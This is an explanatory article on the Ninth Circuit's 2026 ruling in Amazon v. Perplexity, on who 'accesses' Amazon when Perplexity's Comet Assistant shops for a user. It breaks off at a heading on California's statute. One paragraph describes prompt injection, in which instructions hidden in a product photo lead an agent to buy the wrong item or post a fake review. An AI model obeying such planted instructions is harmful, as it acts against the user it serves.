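# The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity: who is responsible when an AI agent enters a website

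## What did the Ninth Circuit decide, and how did the case reach it?

*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* is a US lawsuit over who "accesses" a password-protected website when a customer sends an AI agent there to shop. (An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a product and buying it.) On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that, on the evidence before them, the customer accesses Amazon's computers, not Perplexity, the company that makes and runs the agent. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claims under two anti-hacking laws. One is a federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the other is a state statute, California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The judges set aside an order that would have kept Perplexity's agent out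 of Amazon's customer accounts.

The lawsuit is still undecided. The order was a preliminary injunction, which restrains a party while a case is pending, and the judges considered only how Amazon's claims were likely to fare. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. wrote for the court (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). He limited the holding to the word "access" in the CFAA, as applied to one product's interactions with one website, on the record then before the court. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable for its agent's actions under other kinds of law, such as tort, the law of civil wrongs.

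The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court left two further questions undecided. One is whether Perplexity had authorization, meaning permission to enter Amazon's computers, which is separate from who entered them. The other is whether Amazon had properly shown the financial loss that the CFAA requires. Rijo (2026) therefore goes well beyond the ruling in the subheading of *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, a generally careful account, by telling retailers that no statute now lets them bar agent traffic.

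### The two companies and the product

Amazon is the largest online retailer in North America by annual sales, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Its customers use password-protected accounts to store payment details and delivery addresses, track orders and arrange returns. The lawsuit concerns those accounts. Anyone can view a product page on Amazon.com without signing in, and Amazon did not get an injunction covering that access.

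Perplexity AI is a San Francisco startup best known for a search engine that answers questions in prose. On July 9, 2025, it released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. Comet includes an optional AI agent, which the court calls the Assistant. A user who has signed in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and order a certain kind of lamp, for example. The Assistant then navigates the site inside the user's browser, following instructions that Perplexity's servers send back. The ruling came to depend on the fact that Amazon's servers exchange data with the browser and never directly with Perplexity.

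At first only subscribers to a $200-a-month plan could use Comet. Perplexity made it free to everybody on October 2, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026).

### What a federal appeals court decides, and for whom

A federal lawsuit in the United States normally begins in a district court, where a single judge takes the evidence and presides over any trial. The losing side can appeal to one of thirteen courts of appeals. There, usually three judges read the district court's record and hear the lawyers argue, then decide whether the district judge made a mistake. They don't hear witnesses or collect new evidence.

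How closely an appeals court reviews a decision depends on the kind of decision. A district judge has some latitude over whether to grant a preliminary injunction, so the appeals court reviews the grant for "abuse of discretion". SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a long summary of the opinion, describes the two steps of this review. The appeals judges first check that the district judge identified the correct legal rule, then check whether she applied it in a way that was illogical, implausible, or unsupported by the facts in the record. This standard gives her much less latitude on the meaning of a statute than on questions of fact and judgment, and the Ninth Circuit found the mistake in her analysis of "access", a word in a statute.

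The Ninth Circuit covers nine western states, including California, where Perplexity is based, and Washington, where Amazon is based. A published opinion of the court binds every federal district court in those states. It also binds later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit, until a larger panel of the circuit's judges, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the law. Federal judges elsewhere, such as in New York or Texas, don't have to follow it.

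The CDAFA is a California statute, so California's courts have the final say on what it means and could later interpret it differently than the Ninth Circuit did.

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judges elsewhere will probably look at its opinion closely for that reason.

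### The two claims

The CFAA is the main federal law against hacking. It carries criminal penalties and also lets people who have suffered certain kinds of harm bring a civil suit, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains. Amazon's suit is civil, but the same wording applies in criminal cases. The judges had in mind that if they read "access" broadly in Amazon's favor, prosecutors could use that reading too.

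Amazon sued under section 1030(a)(2) of the act. To win, it has to prove four things about Perplexity.

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a case from 2021, the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system, or a particular part of one such as a file, folder or database.
2. It did so without authorization, or it exceeded the authorization it had. The first phrase fits an outsider with no permission at all. The second, since *Van Buren*, fits somebody who may use the computer but enters a part of it that is off limits to them. It does not fit a person who looks at permitted material for a bad reason.
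3. It thereby obtained information from a protected computer. "Protected" suggests something special, but the definition includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and that takes in practically every server that runs an online shop.
4. The conduct caused a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, to one person or to several together. The trial judge counted the hours that Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet, and found that Amazon had spent "significantly more than $5,000".

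A plaintiff needs all four elements, and the appeals judges stopped at the first, access. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, this claim fails no matter how plainly Amazon refused permission or how much Amazon spent.

The California claim rests on section 502(c)(7) of the state's Penal Code, which covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer, computer system or network, or causes such access. The computer's owner can sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum. This looked like the easier of Amazon's two claims. The CDAFA defines access more broadly than the Supreme Court did for the CFAA, to include "causing input to" the logical, arithmetical or memory functions of a computer, and the words about causing access seem to fit a company that sends instructions remotely. The panel accepted that the definition may be broader but still ruled against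 Amazon, because the provision, like the CFAA, concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and it said the two claims "rise and fall together."

The panel did not consider another CFAA provision, aimed at fraud, because Amazon did not press it on appeal, according to the litigation-services company HaystackID.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

Lawsuits like this one can take years, so Amazon sought a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant out of its customers' accounts in the meantime. To get one, a party must show that it is likely to win its claim on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of equities tips in its favor, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

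Irreparable harm is harm that money awarded at the end of the case could not repair. A lost sale usually doesn't qualify, because its value can be calculated, but a lasting loss of customers' trust may. The balance of equities compares what the defendant would suffer under the order with what the plaintiff would suffer without it.

The first requirement tends to decide the others, because a court has little reason to protect a party from conduct that is probably lawful. It also explains the ruling's cautious wording, because "unlikely to succeed" is a forecast the judges made on an early record. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* likewise tells the firm's clients that the panel did not give a final ruling on the merits. The district judge must now follow the panel's reading of the word "access", but she can reach a different view of how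 the Assistant works if fuller evidence supports one.

### From "Buy with Pro" to the lawsuit

The dispute began before Comet existed. Most of the public information about its first year comes from Amazon's complaint and a letter that Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, sent to Perplexity before the suit, so the following account is largely Amazon's.

In November 2024 Perplexity offered its paying subscribers "Buy with Pro". A subscriber chose a product, and Perplexity ordered it on Amazon through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, some of which had Prime, Amazon's paid membership. Kaba (2025) objects in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that this broke Prime's terms and made returns difficult for customers, because the order was in an account that was not theirs. Amazon first contacted Perplexity about it on November 19, 2024, according to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues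 Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

Comet, which came later, instead used the accounts of customers, who signed in to Amazon in their own browsers. Amazon noticed the Assistant operating in its store, and on August 4, 2025, it contacted Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko. It told him that agents had to identify themselves and that Perplexity's did not have permission to be there. Later that month Amazon put up a technical block, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

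Amazon then contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on September 12 and September 29, 2025. According to the complaint, Srinivas did not deny that Comet was entering Amazon's store without identifying itself. Three days after the second contact, Perplexity opened Comet to the general public.

In a letter to Srinivas dated October 31, 2025, Kaba accused Perplexity of violating both the CFAA and the CDAFA and gave the company until 5 p.m. on Monday, November 3, to confirm that it would comply with his demands. His central complaint was that the Assistant was disguised. Comet identified itself to websites in the same way as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not readily tell the Assistant from a person. Kaba demanded that Perplexity identify the agent openly and stop evading Amazon's technical measures. He did not object to shopping agents as such, and wrote that Amazon saw "significant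 potential" in them. But he insisted that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its store, and Amazon could turn the agent away once it identified itself.

Amazon sued in the federal district court in San Francisco on November 4, 2025, the day after the deadline, and asked for a preliminary injunction. (Some reports date the lawsuit to March 2026, when the district judge ruled on that request.) Amazon also sought a permanent ban, destruction of the data that Perplexity had obtained, a list of every Amazon account that anyone had entered through Comet, and compensatory, statutory and punitive damages. In its complaint, Amazon claimed losses of well over $260,000.

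Perplexity replied the same day with a blog post, "Bullying is Not Innovation". It argued that users were entitled to an assistant of their choice, and that Amazon wanted to stop them so it could keep showing them advertisements. It added that Comet stores a user's sign-in details on the user's device and never on Perplexity's servers.

### The injunction of March 9, 2026

Judge Maxine M. Chesney heard argument on March 6, 2026, indicated that she leaned toward Amazon, and granted the injunction in a short written order three days later. She found that Amazon had met all four requirements, though Wilson Sonsini's lawyers report that she thought its chances of success were a close question. She reasoned that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and that under an earlier Ninth Circuit decision the user's permission was not enough once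 Amazon had refused permission.

According to PPC Land, Chesney's order prohibited Perplexity, its employees and anyone acting in concert with it from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected computer systems, or trying to, and from creating, using or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose. She defined an AI agent broadly as any program deployed through Comet that can act on third-party websites for a user, whether entirely or only partly on its own.

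Perplexity also had to destroy every copy of the Amazon customer data it had obtained through the Assistant, including copies held by outside suppliers such as web hosts. It had to tell its officers and staff about the order and, within 30 days of the Ninth Circuit's decision on whether to suspend the injunction, certify in a written declaration that it had complied.

Perplexity argued that the injunction would make it lose its lead in AI-assisted shopping and its whole multimillion-dollar investment in Comet. Chesney answered that Comet could still operate on the rest of the web. The two sides also disagreed over a bond, the security that a plaintiff may have to post to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Perplexity asked for $1 billion, based on its market valuation. Chesney required no bond because the order did not put the entire company at stake and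 she could not estimate from the record the value of the part that was at stake.

The district judge suspended her injunction for seven days so that Perplexity could turn to the Ninth Circuit, but refused to suspend it for the length of the appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (March 17, 2026) reports that the appeals court paused the injunction just as it was due to take effect that day, and kept it on hold while considering the appeal. Judges Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay granted the pause; neither sat on the panel that later decided the case.

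As a result, the injunction never took effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes. The Assistant kept its access to Amazon accounts, although several reports on the case, including Rijo's, say it was shut out until the August ruling. Perplexity did spend those months under an order that could have taken effect if it lost the appeal, which is a real burden on a young product.

### The appeal

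Both sides filed their main written arguments in April 2026. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to stifle AI rivals. Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reports that Amazon's brief called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law. Outside groups with an interest in the case filed amicus briefs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the two laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the panel drew on that brief to describe how Comet works. Trade associations for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs, which suggests that many businesses expect AI agents at their own sign-in pages.

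The judges heard the case in Seattle on June 11, 2026. One judge expressed concern about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, given that Amazon's case relied on a computer-fraud law passed decades before tools like Perplexity's existed (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

The court issued its opinion, No. 26-1444, on August 4. Smith wrote it for a unanimous panel that included Circuit Judge Eric C. Tung and Judge John Charles Hinderaker. Hinderaker is a district judge from Arizona who sat with the appeals court for this case, as federal district judges commonly do.

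The panel concluded that Amazon was unlikely to show access by Perplexity, and it also found for Perplexity on the other three requirements for an injunction. It considered Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and so spoil the shopping experience. The judges found this abstract, and reasoned that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant. They also found the evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited, and HaystackID adds that Amazon's own expert had been unable to fully reproduce the claimed risks. The balance of equities favored Perplexity because an injunction would harm it and Amazon had not shown a probable violation. On the public interest, Smith wrote that an injunction would leave consumers with less choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

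The panel vacated, or canceled, the injunction and remanded the case, sending it back to Chesney.

After losing before a three-judge panel, Amazon could still petition the Ninth Circuit for rehearing en banc, in which a larger bench, of eleven judges in this circuit, decides the appeal afresh. A majority of the court's active judges must vote to grant rehearing, and they seldom do. Amazon filed its petition on August 18, according to FindLaw, the last day of the 14-day period that the rules ordinarily allow. It argued that the panel had been wrong to lift the injunction, and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless".

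On September 10, 2026, the court refused Amazon's request and left the August 4 ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the next day. Some reports date the ruling itself to September, presumably because of this refusal. Amazon's claims under both statutes are still pending in Chesney's court, and no injunction is in force.

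## How does Perplexity's assistant act on Amazon's website?

When the Assistant shops on Amazon, three sets of computers take part: the user's own machine, Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers.

The panel took its description of how they work together from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and three smaller organizations, all of which wanted Perplexity to win. The court wrote that EFF's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly," as EFF noted after the ruling.

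According to the brief, Comet combines three systems, though it may look like a single AI agent running on Perplexity's servers. The browser, which Perplexity built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome, runs on the user's computer and is the only part that communicates with Amazon. The Assistant also runs on the user's computer, inside the browser. The AI systems that work out what the Assistant should do next run on Perplexity's servers.

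### One errand, step by step

Suppose a user has Amazon's home page open in Comet and wants a particular coffee grinder. The steps below combine EFF's account with the one in Perplexity's opening appeal brief, which PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) summarizes.

1. The user signs in to Amazon by typing a password, as in any browser. The browser sends the password to Amazon's server, which sends back a cookie, a string of characters that will identify this customer from then on. The browser stores the cookie on the user's computer. Perplexity's servers play no part in this.
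2. The user clicks a tab in the corner of the window to switch on the Assistant, and types "find this coffee grinder and buy it". The user's computer sends Perplexity's servers the request, along with a screenshot of the open page or a copy of its HTML, the code that describes the page's text and layout.
3. An AI model on Perplexity's servers works out the next action, such as searching for the grinder by name. The servers send that instruction to the user's computer and send nothing to Amazon.
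4. The Assistant carries out the instruction inside the browser, by filling in the search box and clicking the button.
5. The browser requests the search results from Amazon's server and attaches the cookie, just as it would if the user had clicked. Amazon's server recognizes the account and returns the page to the browser.
6. The Assistant captures the new page and sends it to Perplexity, and the cycle repeats to open the grinder's page, add it to the cart and reach the checkout.
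7. The Assistant needs the user's approval to buy. Once the user gives it, the browser sends the order to Amazon.

Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a security analysis of the browser, describes two connections between the browser and Perplexity's servers. The first carries the conversation that the user sees in a sidebar. When the model has to act on a web page, the servers send a message over this connection, and the sidebar passes the task to an extension, a small add-on program inside the browser. The extension then opens the second connection.

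The user can watch all this happen. Comet tints the browser window while the agent works and lists the agent's actions in the sidebar, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents hosted at MIT.

### Who holds the password, and what Perplexity receives

The EFF brief supports Perplexity's statement that the company never receives the user's password. Perplexity adds that the Assistant can't sign in to an Amazon account by itself. Before the lawsuit, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused Perplexity of using agents "to log into user accounts" and pointed out that its terms of use and privacy notice gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods. Those documents are a fair reason for suspicion, but they don't show what Comet actually sent.

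Once the user has signed in, the cookie matters more than the password. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical commentary by a former Mozilla engineer, explains that a website basically treats an agent with the user's cookies and passwords as the user, while an agent without them might as well be on a stranger's computer. The browser attaches the cookie to each request, so the AI model never needs access to it. Perplexity's servers can therefore direct actions inside an Amazon account without holding the account's credentials.

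Perplexity does receive some of the information in a user's Amazon account. EFF and its co-signers write that no part of Comet reaches private information, such as past purchases, unless a page displays it because the user opened that page or told the Assistant to. But buying a product requires going through the checkout, and a screenshot of a checkout page can easily include a home address. Perplexity says it encrypts the captured pages in transit, uses them only to complete the task or find software errors, and deletes them automatically within 30 days. It also says the Assistant never sends more than the user can see in the browser window.

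That last assurance is easier to accept for screenshots than for HTML. A page's code usually contains more than the window shows, so the Assistant would have to trim the copy before sending it. This difference matters because Harness' *Reverse Engineering Comet* (2025) found that Comet was working without screenshots in September 2025. Harness has a rival automation tool that does use them.

*Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers* reports that Comet also sends some data to Perplexity when the Assistant is off. The tester switched off the Assistant and every privacy and security toggle, then typed in the address of a personal website while recording the browser's traffic. Comet sent the address to Perplexity, and was still doing so in late June 2026. The tester seems to have ties to Brave, a competing browser, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat.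 The result complicates the EFF brief's statement that a browser stores browsing history locally, but it doesn't affect the brief's main point, because the data still goes from the user's computer to Perplexity and not from Perplexity to Amazon.

### How far Amazon agreed

Amazon's own expert accepted that point. In the district court, the expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com", and that Amazon's data went first to the user's browser and only then to Perplexity. The two companies therefore agreed on the route. (An agent that runs on the developer's computers would take a different route, with requests reaching Amazon from the developer.)

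Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about how much Perplexity's part in the process mattered. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers actively direct what the Assistant does inside customers' accounts. At the June hearing, its lawyer said that "if you sever the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, everything stops," according to Educated Guesswork's transcript of the recording. The lawyer argued that nothing more would go into the cart, whereas the shopping ought to continue if only the user were accessing Amazon.

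The judges accepted that the Assistant depends on Perplexity, but this did not change their holding on access. They wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

The lawyer's test proves less about the engineering than it seems to. Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity runs the model on its own servers for commercial reasons and could instead provide a less powerful model that runs on the user's computer. The Assistant would then keep shopping even with the connection to Perplexity cut, and Amazon would presumably still object.

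But the same commentary casts doubt on the opposite inference, that the user must be in charge because the requests leave the user's computer. Perplexity can update Comet remotely, and in principle a company in its position could also send the browser commands unrelated to the user's request. Nobody in the case seems to have shown that Perplexity did this. Still, it takes more than tracing a request to the user's computer to establish who decided to send it.

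### What the Assistant adds to an ordinary browser

Every browser does many things its user never asks for. One click on a product link can make it send dozens of requests for photographs, fonts, advertisements and the small programs that make the page work. The browser sends the cookie with the requests to keep the customer signed in. Chrome and Firefox store and send these cookies the same way Comet does, as the EFF brief points out. Many browsers also offer autofill, which enters a saved name, address or card number into a form.

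An ordinary browser does all of this by following fixed rules. It fetches the photographs listed in the page's code, and its autofill finds the postal code box and fills it in. It doesn't compare three grinders with similar names and pick one.

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* says that a language model translates the user's request into a command in a predetermined format, and other software executes the command. If the user hasn't specified which of the three grinders to buy, the model selects one on Perplexity's servers and the Assistant clicks on it on the user's computer. The user asks for a grinder and, at the end, approves the purchase.

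An AI agent that reads web pages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, which a plain browser is not. Language models don't reliably separate their user's instructions from the other text they process, so an attacker can get the agent to follow instructions planted in a page. Educated Guesswork gives the example of instructions hidden in a product photograph on Amazon's own site, which might lead an agent to buy the wrong thing or post a fake review. Amazon cited this risk in its complaint as a reason agents should identify themselves. Educated Guesswork agrees that nobody fully knows how to prevent such attacks, but doubts that they are worse for Amazon's customers than the security holes that regularly turn up in every browser.

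### Why Comet looked like Google Chrome

Whenever a browser requests a page, it sends the website a line of text, called the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. The browser's maker decides what the line contains.

These strings don't reliably identify a browser. Chrome's begins with "Mozilla/5.0", a name associated with Firefox, then mentions Apple's browser technology, and ends with "Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36". Educated Guesswork explains that many websites search the string for a familiar name and withhold features from browsers they don't recognize, so makers of new browsers include the names of established ones. Vivaldi and Brave, which are also based on Chromium, send Chrome's string much of the time.

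According to Amazon's complaint, Comet sent Chrome's user-agent string even when the Assistant was in control, which was the disguise Kaba had objected to. PPC Land reports that the complaint contrasts this with other browsers that contain AI agents, which use a distinct string to mark the agent's requests. Amazon also alleges that when it raised the matter in early August 2025, Perplexity's chief business officer denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company was advertising it as agentic.

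Amazon's engineers then had to recognize the Assistant by other means. According to the complaint, they analyzed network traffic and browser data to find technical traits that distinguished its activity from that of ordinary customers. On August 19, 2025, Amazon introduced a block meant to keep the Assistant out of private customer accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that evaded the block. Browsers update often, so the timing alone doesn't prove what the update was for, but it seems unlikely that a release restored access within a day by coincidence.

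Amazon regards the episode as trespass. Its lawyers wrote in the complaint, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), that the trespass is "no less unlawful" for involving "code rather than a lockpick". The panel left open the question of authorization, including whether a barrier against a piece of software withdraws permission under the CFAA when the customer using the software is still welcome.

Perplexity replies that Comet's user-agent string is substantially the same as those of other Chromium browsers, including Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera, and that no law requires it to use a particular one. The comparison is a little generous, because Edge and Opera normally add a short label at the end of theirs. Common practice also explains only why Comet would pass for Chrome while a person is browsing, not why it gives no sign when the Assistant takes over, which is Amazon's concern.

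Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising and argues that labeling the Assistant as an AI agent would let Amazon block it. Amazon's complaint lends the accusation some support, since it discusses advertising at length, but it also contains a more ordinary reason for wanting to identify agents. Amazon charges advertisers for ads shown to people, so it has to detect and remove views from automated agents before billing them.

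## Why did the court say that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon?

The panel discusses access for about seven pages of the opinion, but much of that restates the two companies' arguments and older cases. The reasoning itself is short, and the summary below changes Judge Smith's order slightly.

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company.
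2. The Assistant is a tool, not a person, so it can't be the one who accesses.
3. To access a computer system is to enter it, or to enter a part of it.
4. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.
5. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entry.
6. So the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Steps 1 to 3 interpret the statute and would apply to any AI agent. Steps 4 to 6 depend on the evidence about Comet.

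### A tool, not a person

To define "whoever", Smith cited an online dictionary and a definition in the federal criminal code that lists individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies, but not software. That definition comes from the code's chapter on firearms, but the Dictionary Act, a general law on how to read federal statutes, defines the word in nearly the same way. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced it may be, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."

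It is hard to dispute that the software isn't a "whoever," but Amazon didn't need to dispute it. Amazon had sued Perplexity, not the Assistant, and argued that Perplexity was answerable for what the Assistant did. Companies are on the list, so Perplexity can be a "whoever" just as a customer can. Ruling out the software therefore doesn't settle which of the two accessed Amazon.

Some accounts of the case skip over this. Rijo summarizes the ruling as if the user must be the one accessing the site because the agent is a tool. McCarthy ends his post by describing the main issue as whether Perplexity's tool was a "person". ZwillGen matches the opinion better, treating the software's status and Perplexity's role as separate findings. Shortly after the "tool" passage, the panel asks whether Perplexity uses that tool to access Amazon's computers. It would have had no reason to ask this if the passage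 had settled the matter.

The passage does rule out the conclusion that nobody accessed the account because software made all the clicks. The statute requires intentional access. At the June hearing, Judge Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity argued that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do. A court that treats the program as a tool has to look for the intent in a person or a company.

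*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) finds the same approach in agency law, the law on people who act for others. Agency law has long treated computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". But that phrase doesn't settle this case either, because a customer and Perplexity both use the Assistant in some sense.

### Who entered?

The panel took its definition of access from the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision. Both sides in that case agreed that the defendant, a police sergeant, had accessed the computer. The Supreme Court therefore had no reason to say who accesses a computer when two parties each contribute.

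The strongest part of the panel's argument is the evidence about the data's route, which neither company disputed. That evidence strongly supports the technical half of EFF's view that the result was right "as both a legal and technical matter".

The route the data takes can't settle the legal question alone. Suppose a hacker takes control of somebody's laptop and uses it to get into a bank's server. Most people would say that the hacker accessed the server, even though the bank exchanged data only with the laptop. The panel evidently recognized this, because after describing the route, the judges wrote that they "must nevertheless determine" whether Perplexity accesses Amazon through the Assistant.

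The ruling therefore depends mostly on step 5, the claim that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as entry. The panel stated this in two sentences and did not explain how Perplexity differs from the hacker with the laptop, who may also receive screenshots and send instructions.

The obvious difference is that Comet's user asked for the task to be done. The panel seems to have relied on this when it wrote that the user accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant". The distinction is sensible, but it concerns consent and purpose, not which computers communicate with each other. Wu criticizes the ruling along these lines, arguing that the panel decided who accesses a site by looking at the agent's architecture, meaning the place from which it communicates. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. On the evidence so far, that test would favor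 Perplexity too.

### The comparison with Safari

Perplexity's main analogy was to Apple's browser, Safari. In its opening brief, the company argued that when a customer visits Amazon in Safari from her own computer, nobody says that Apple has accessed Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity said the same is true when Safari automatically fills in her address and payment details at checkout.

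Amazon replied that a traditional browser passively displays pages, whereas Perplexity's servers direct what the Assistant does. It cited Perplexity's own statements that the Assistant communicates with those servers to "determine appropriate actions" in Amazon's store and "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

The comparison with Safari's autofill works well for how requests reach Amazon, because in both cases the browser on the user's machine holds the login and sends the requests. It works less well for how decisions are made, since autofill follows fixed rules, while a model on Perplexity's servers may choose between similar products. Amazon exaggerates when it calls ordinary browsers passive, because autofill completes forms for the user, but the Safari comparison doesn't answer Amazon's point about who makes the choices.

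The panel didn't decide which side was right, as Rijo notes. It accepted part of Amazon's point, saying that the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively, unlike the browser extension in an earlier case, *BrandTotal*. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that an AI agent is legally the same as a browser.

At the hearing, Judge Tung tried a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. He later joined the unanimous opinion. The way Comet handles logins supports the panel's conclusion, although the panel didn't discuss it. The cookie that opens the account stays in the user's browser, so Perplexity is giving directions to a user who still holds the key.

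Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, compares the case to a copyright dispute known as *Cablevision*. In that case, a company offered remote video recording, and the court held that its customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By that logic, a Comet user who types "buy this coffee grinder" is the one acting, regardless of what technology carries out the request. However, pressing a button to record a program leaves the company very little to decide, and Comet users may leave Perplexity a good deal more.

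### The user who never mentioned Amazon

In its petition for rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon wrote that some users give the Assistant a generic request such as "order paper towels". It said Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then directs the Assistant to enter Amazon's store, present the user's stored credentials and click through secured pages. Amazon concluded that such a user never chose to visit Amazon, and that Perplexity made all the decisions.

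The panel's conclusion that the user accesses Amazon best fits the user it described, who directs the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.com. A good objection is that someone who asks only for paper towels hasn't decided to enter Amazon.

Perplexity could reasonably answer that people don't choose every server their browsers contact, and nobody concludes that the browser's maker has accessed the ones they didn't choose. The user in Amazon's example has also signed in to Amazon earlier and must approve the purchase, but the Assistant is already inside the account by the time the user approves it. The court's refusal to rehear the case doesn't resolve any of this, because it isn't a ruling on the petition's arguments.

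Amazon also argued that the panel had failed to defer to Judge Chesney's fact-finding (MLex, 2026) and had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). This complaint has some merit. Chesney had found "strong evidence" that Perplexity accesses customers' accounts through Comet. The panel held that she "erred" in her analysis of access, but it didn't specify whether she had chosen the wrong legal rule or had applied the right one unreasonably.

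The best defense of the panel is that nobody disputed the route to Amazon, so only the legal meaning of those facts remained, and Judge Chesney had little discretion over that. This defense is weaker on how much Perplexity controls the Assistant, a largely factual question that neither court examined in depth.

### Lenity, hacking and the risk to shoppers

The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in favor of the accused. The rule applies even in a civil suit like Amazon's because "access" has to mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The rule is meant to ensure that people have fair warning of what the criminal law forbids, and Amazon's repeated instructions to Perplexity to stay out didn't provide that warning. McCarthy is pleased that the panel used the rule, which he thinks courts always seem to forget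 when they enforce the CFAA.

The panel acknowledged that lenity applies only if a statute is "truly ambiguous", but it never quite said that "access" is ambiguous. It wrote that even if Amazon's approach were reasonable, holding Perplexity liable would require a novel interpretation, far from the statute's purpose. The lenity argument is probably a fallback. If it remains doubtful whether sending instructions can count as entry, Perplexity gets the benefit of the doubt.

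Lenity is a useful fallback because the panel's brief treatment of that question leaves some doubt. But it only helps with doubts about what the law means, not with doubts about how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant, so better evidence of that control could still change the outcome.

The law is meant to prevent people from intruding on other people's computers, specifically by hacking. The original 1984 law covered only government computers and those containing national security information or financial data. Congress extended it in 1996 to the much broader category of "protected" computers, but the Ninth Circuit has resisted turning it into a general law against misusing information. Buying a coffee grinder through one's own account is very different from hacking.

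Amazon, however, says Perplexity got past a technical block after being told to stay out, which sounds more like intrusion. In a footnote, the panel noted but did not resolve a dispute over whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it. Evading a block matters mainly to the question of authorization, which the panel did not decide. The argument from purpose is therefore more persuasive about shoppers than about Perplexity.

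The panel also worried that shoppers could be prosecuted. If Perplexity commits a crime by entering Amazon's computers, a customer who asks it to do so might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding and abetting. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress would have exposed ordinary users to that risk.

This counts against Amazon's reading, but the panel's reading doesn't obviously make users safer. If the user accesses Amazon, and a court later finds the access unauthorized, the user would be the main offender rather than an accomplice. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users under the same two statutes. That would depend on whether their access was authorized, and users at least have their own Amazon accounts.

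### California's broader statute

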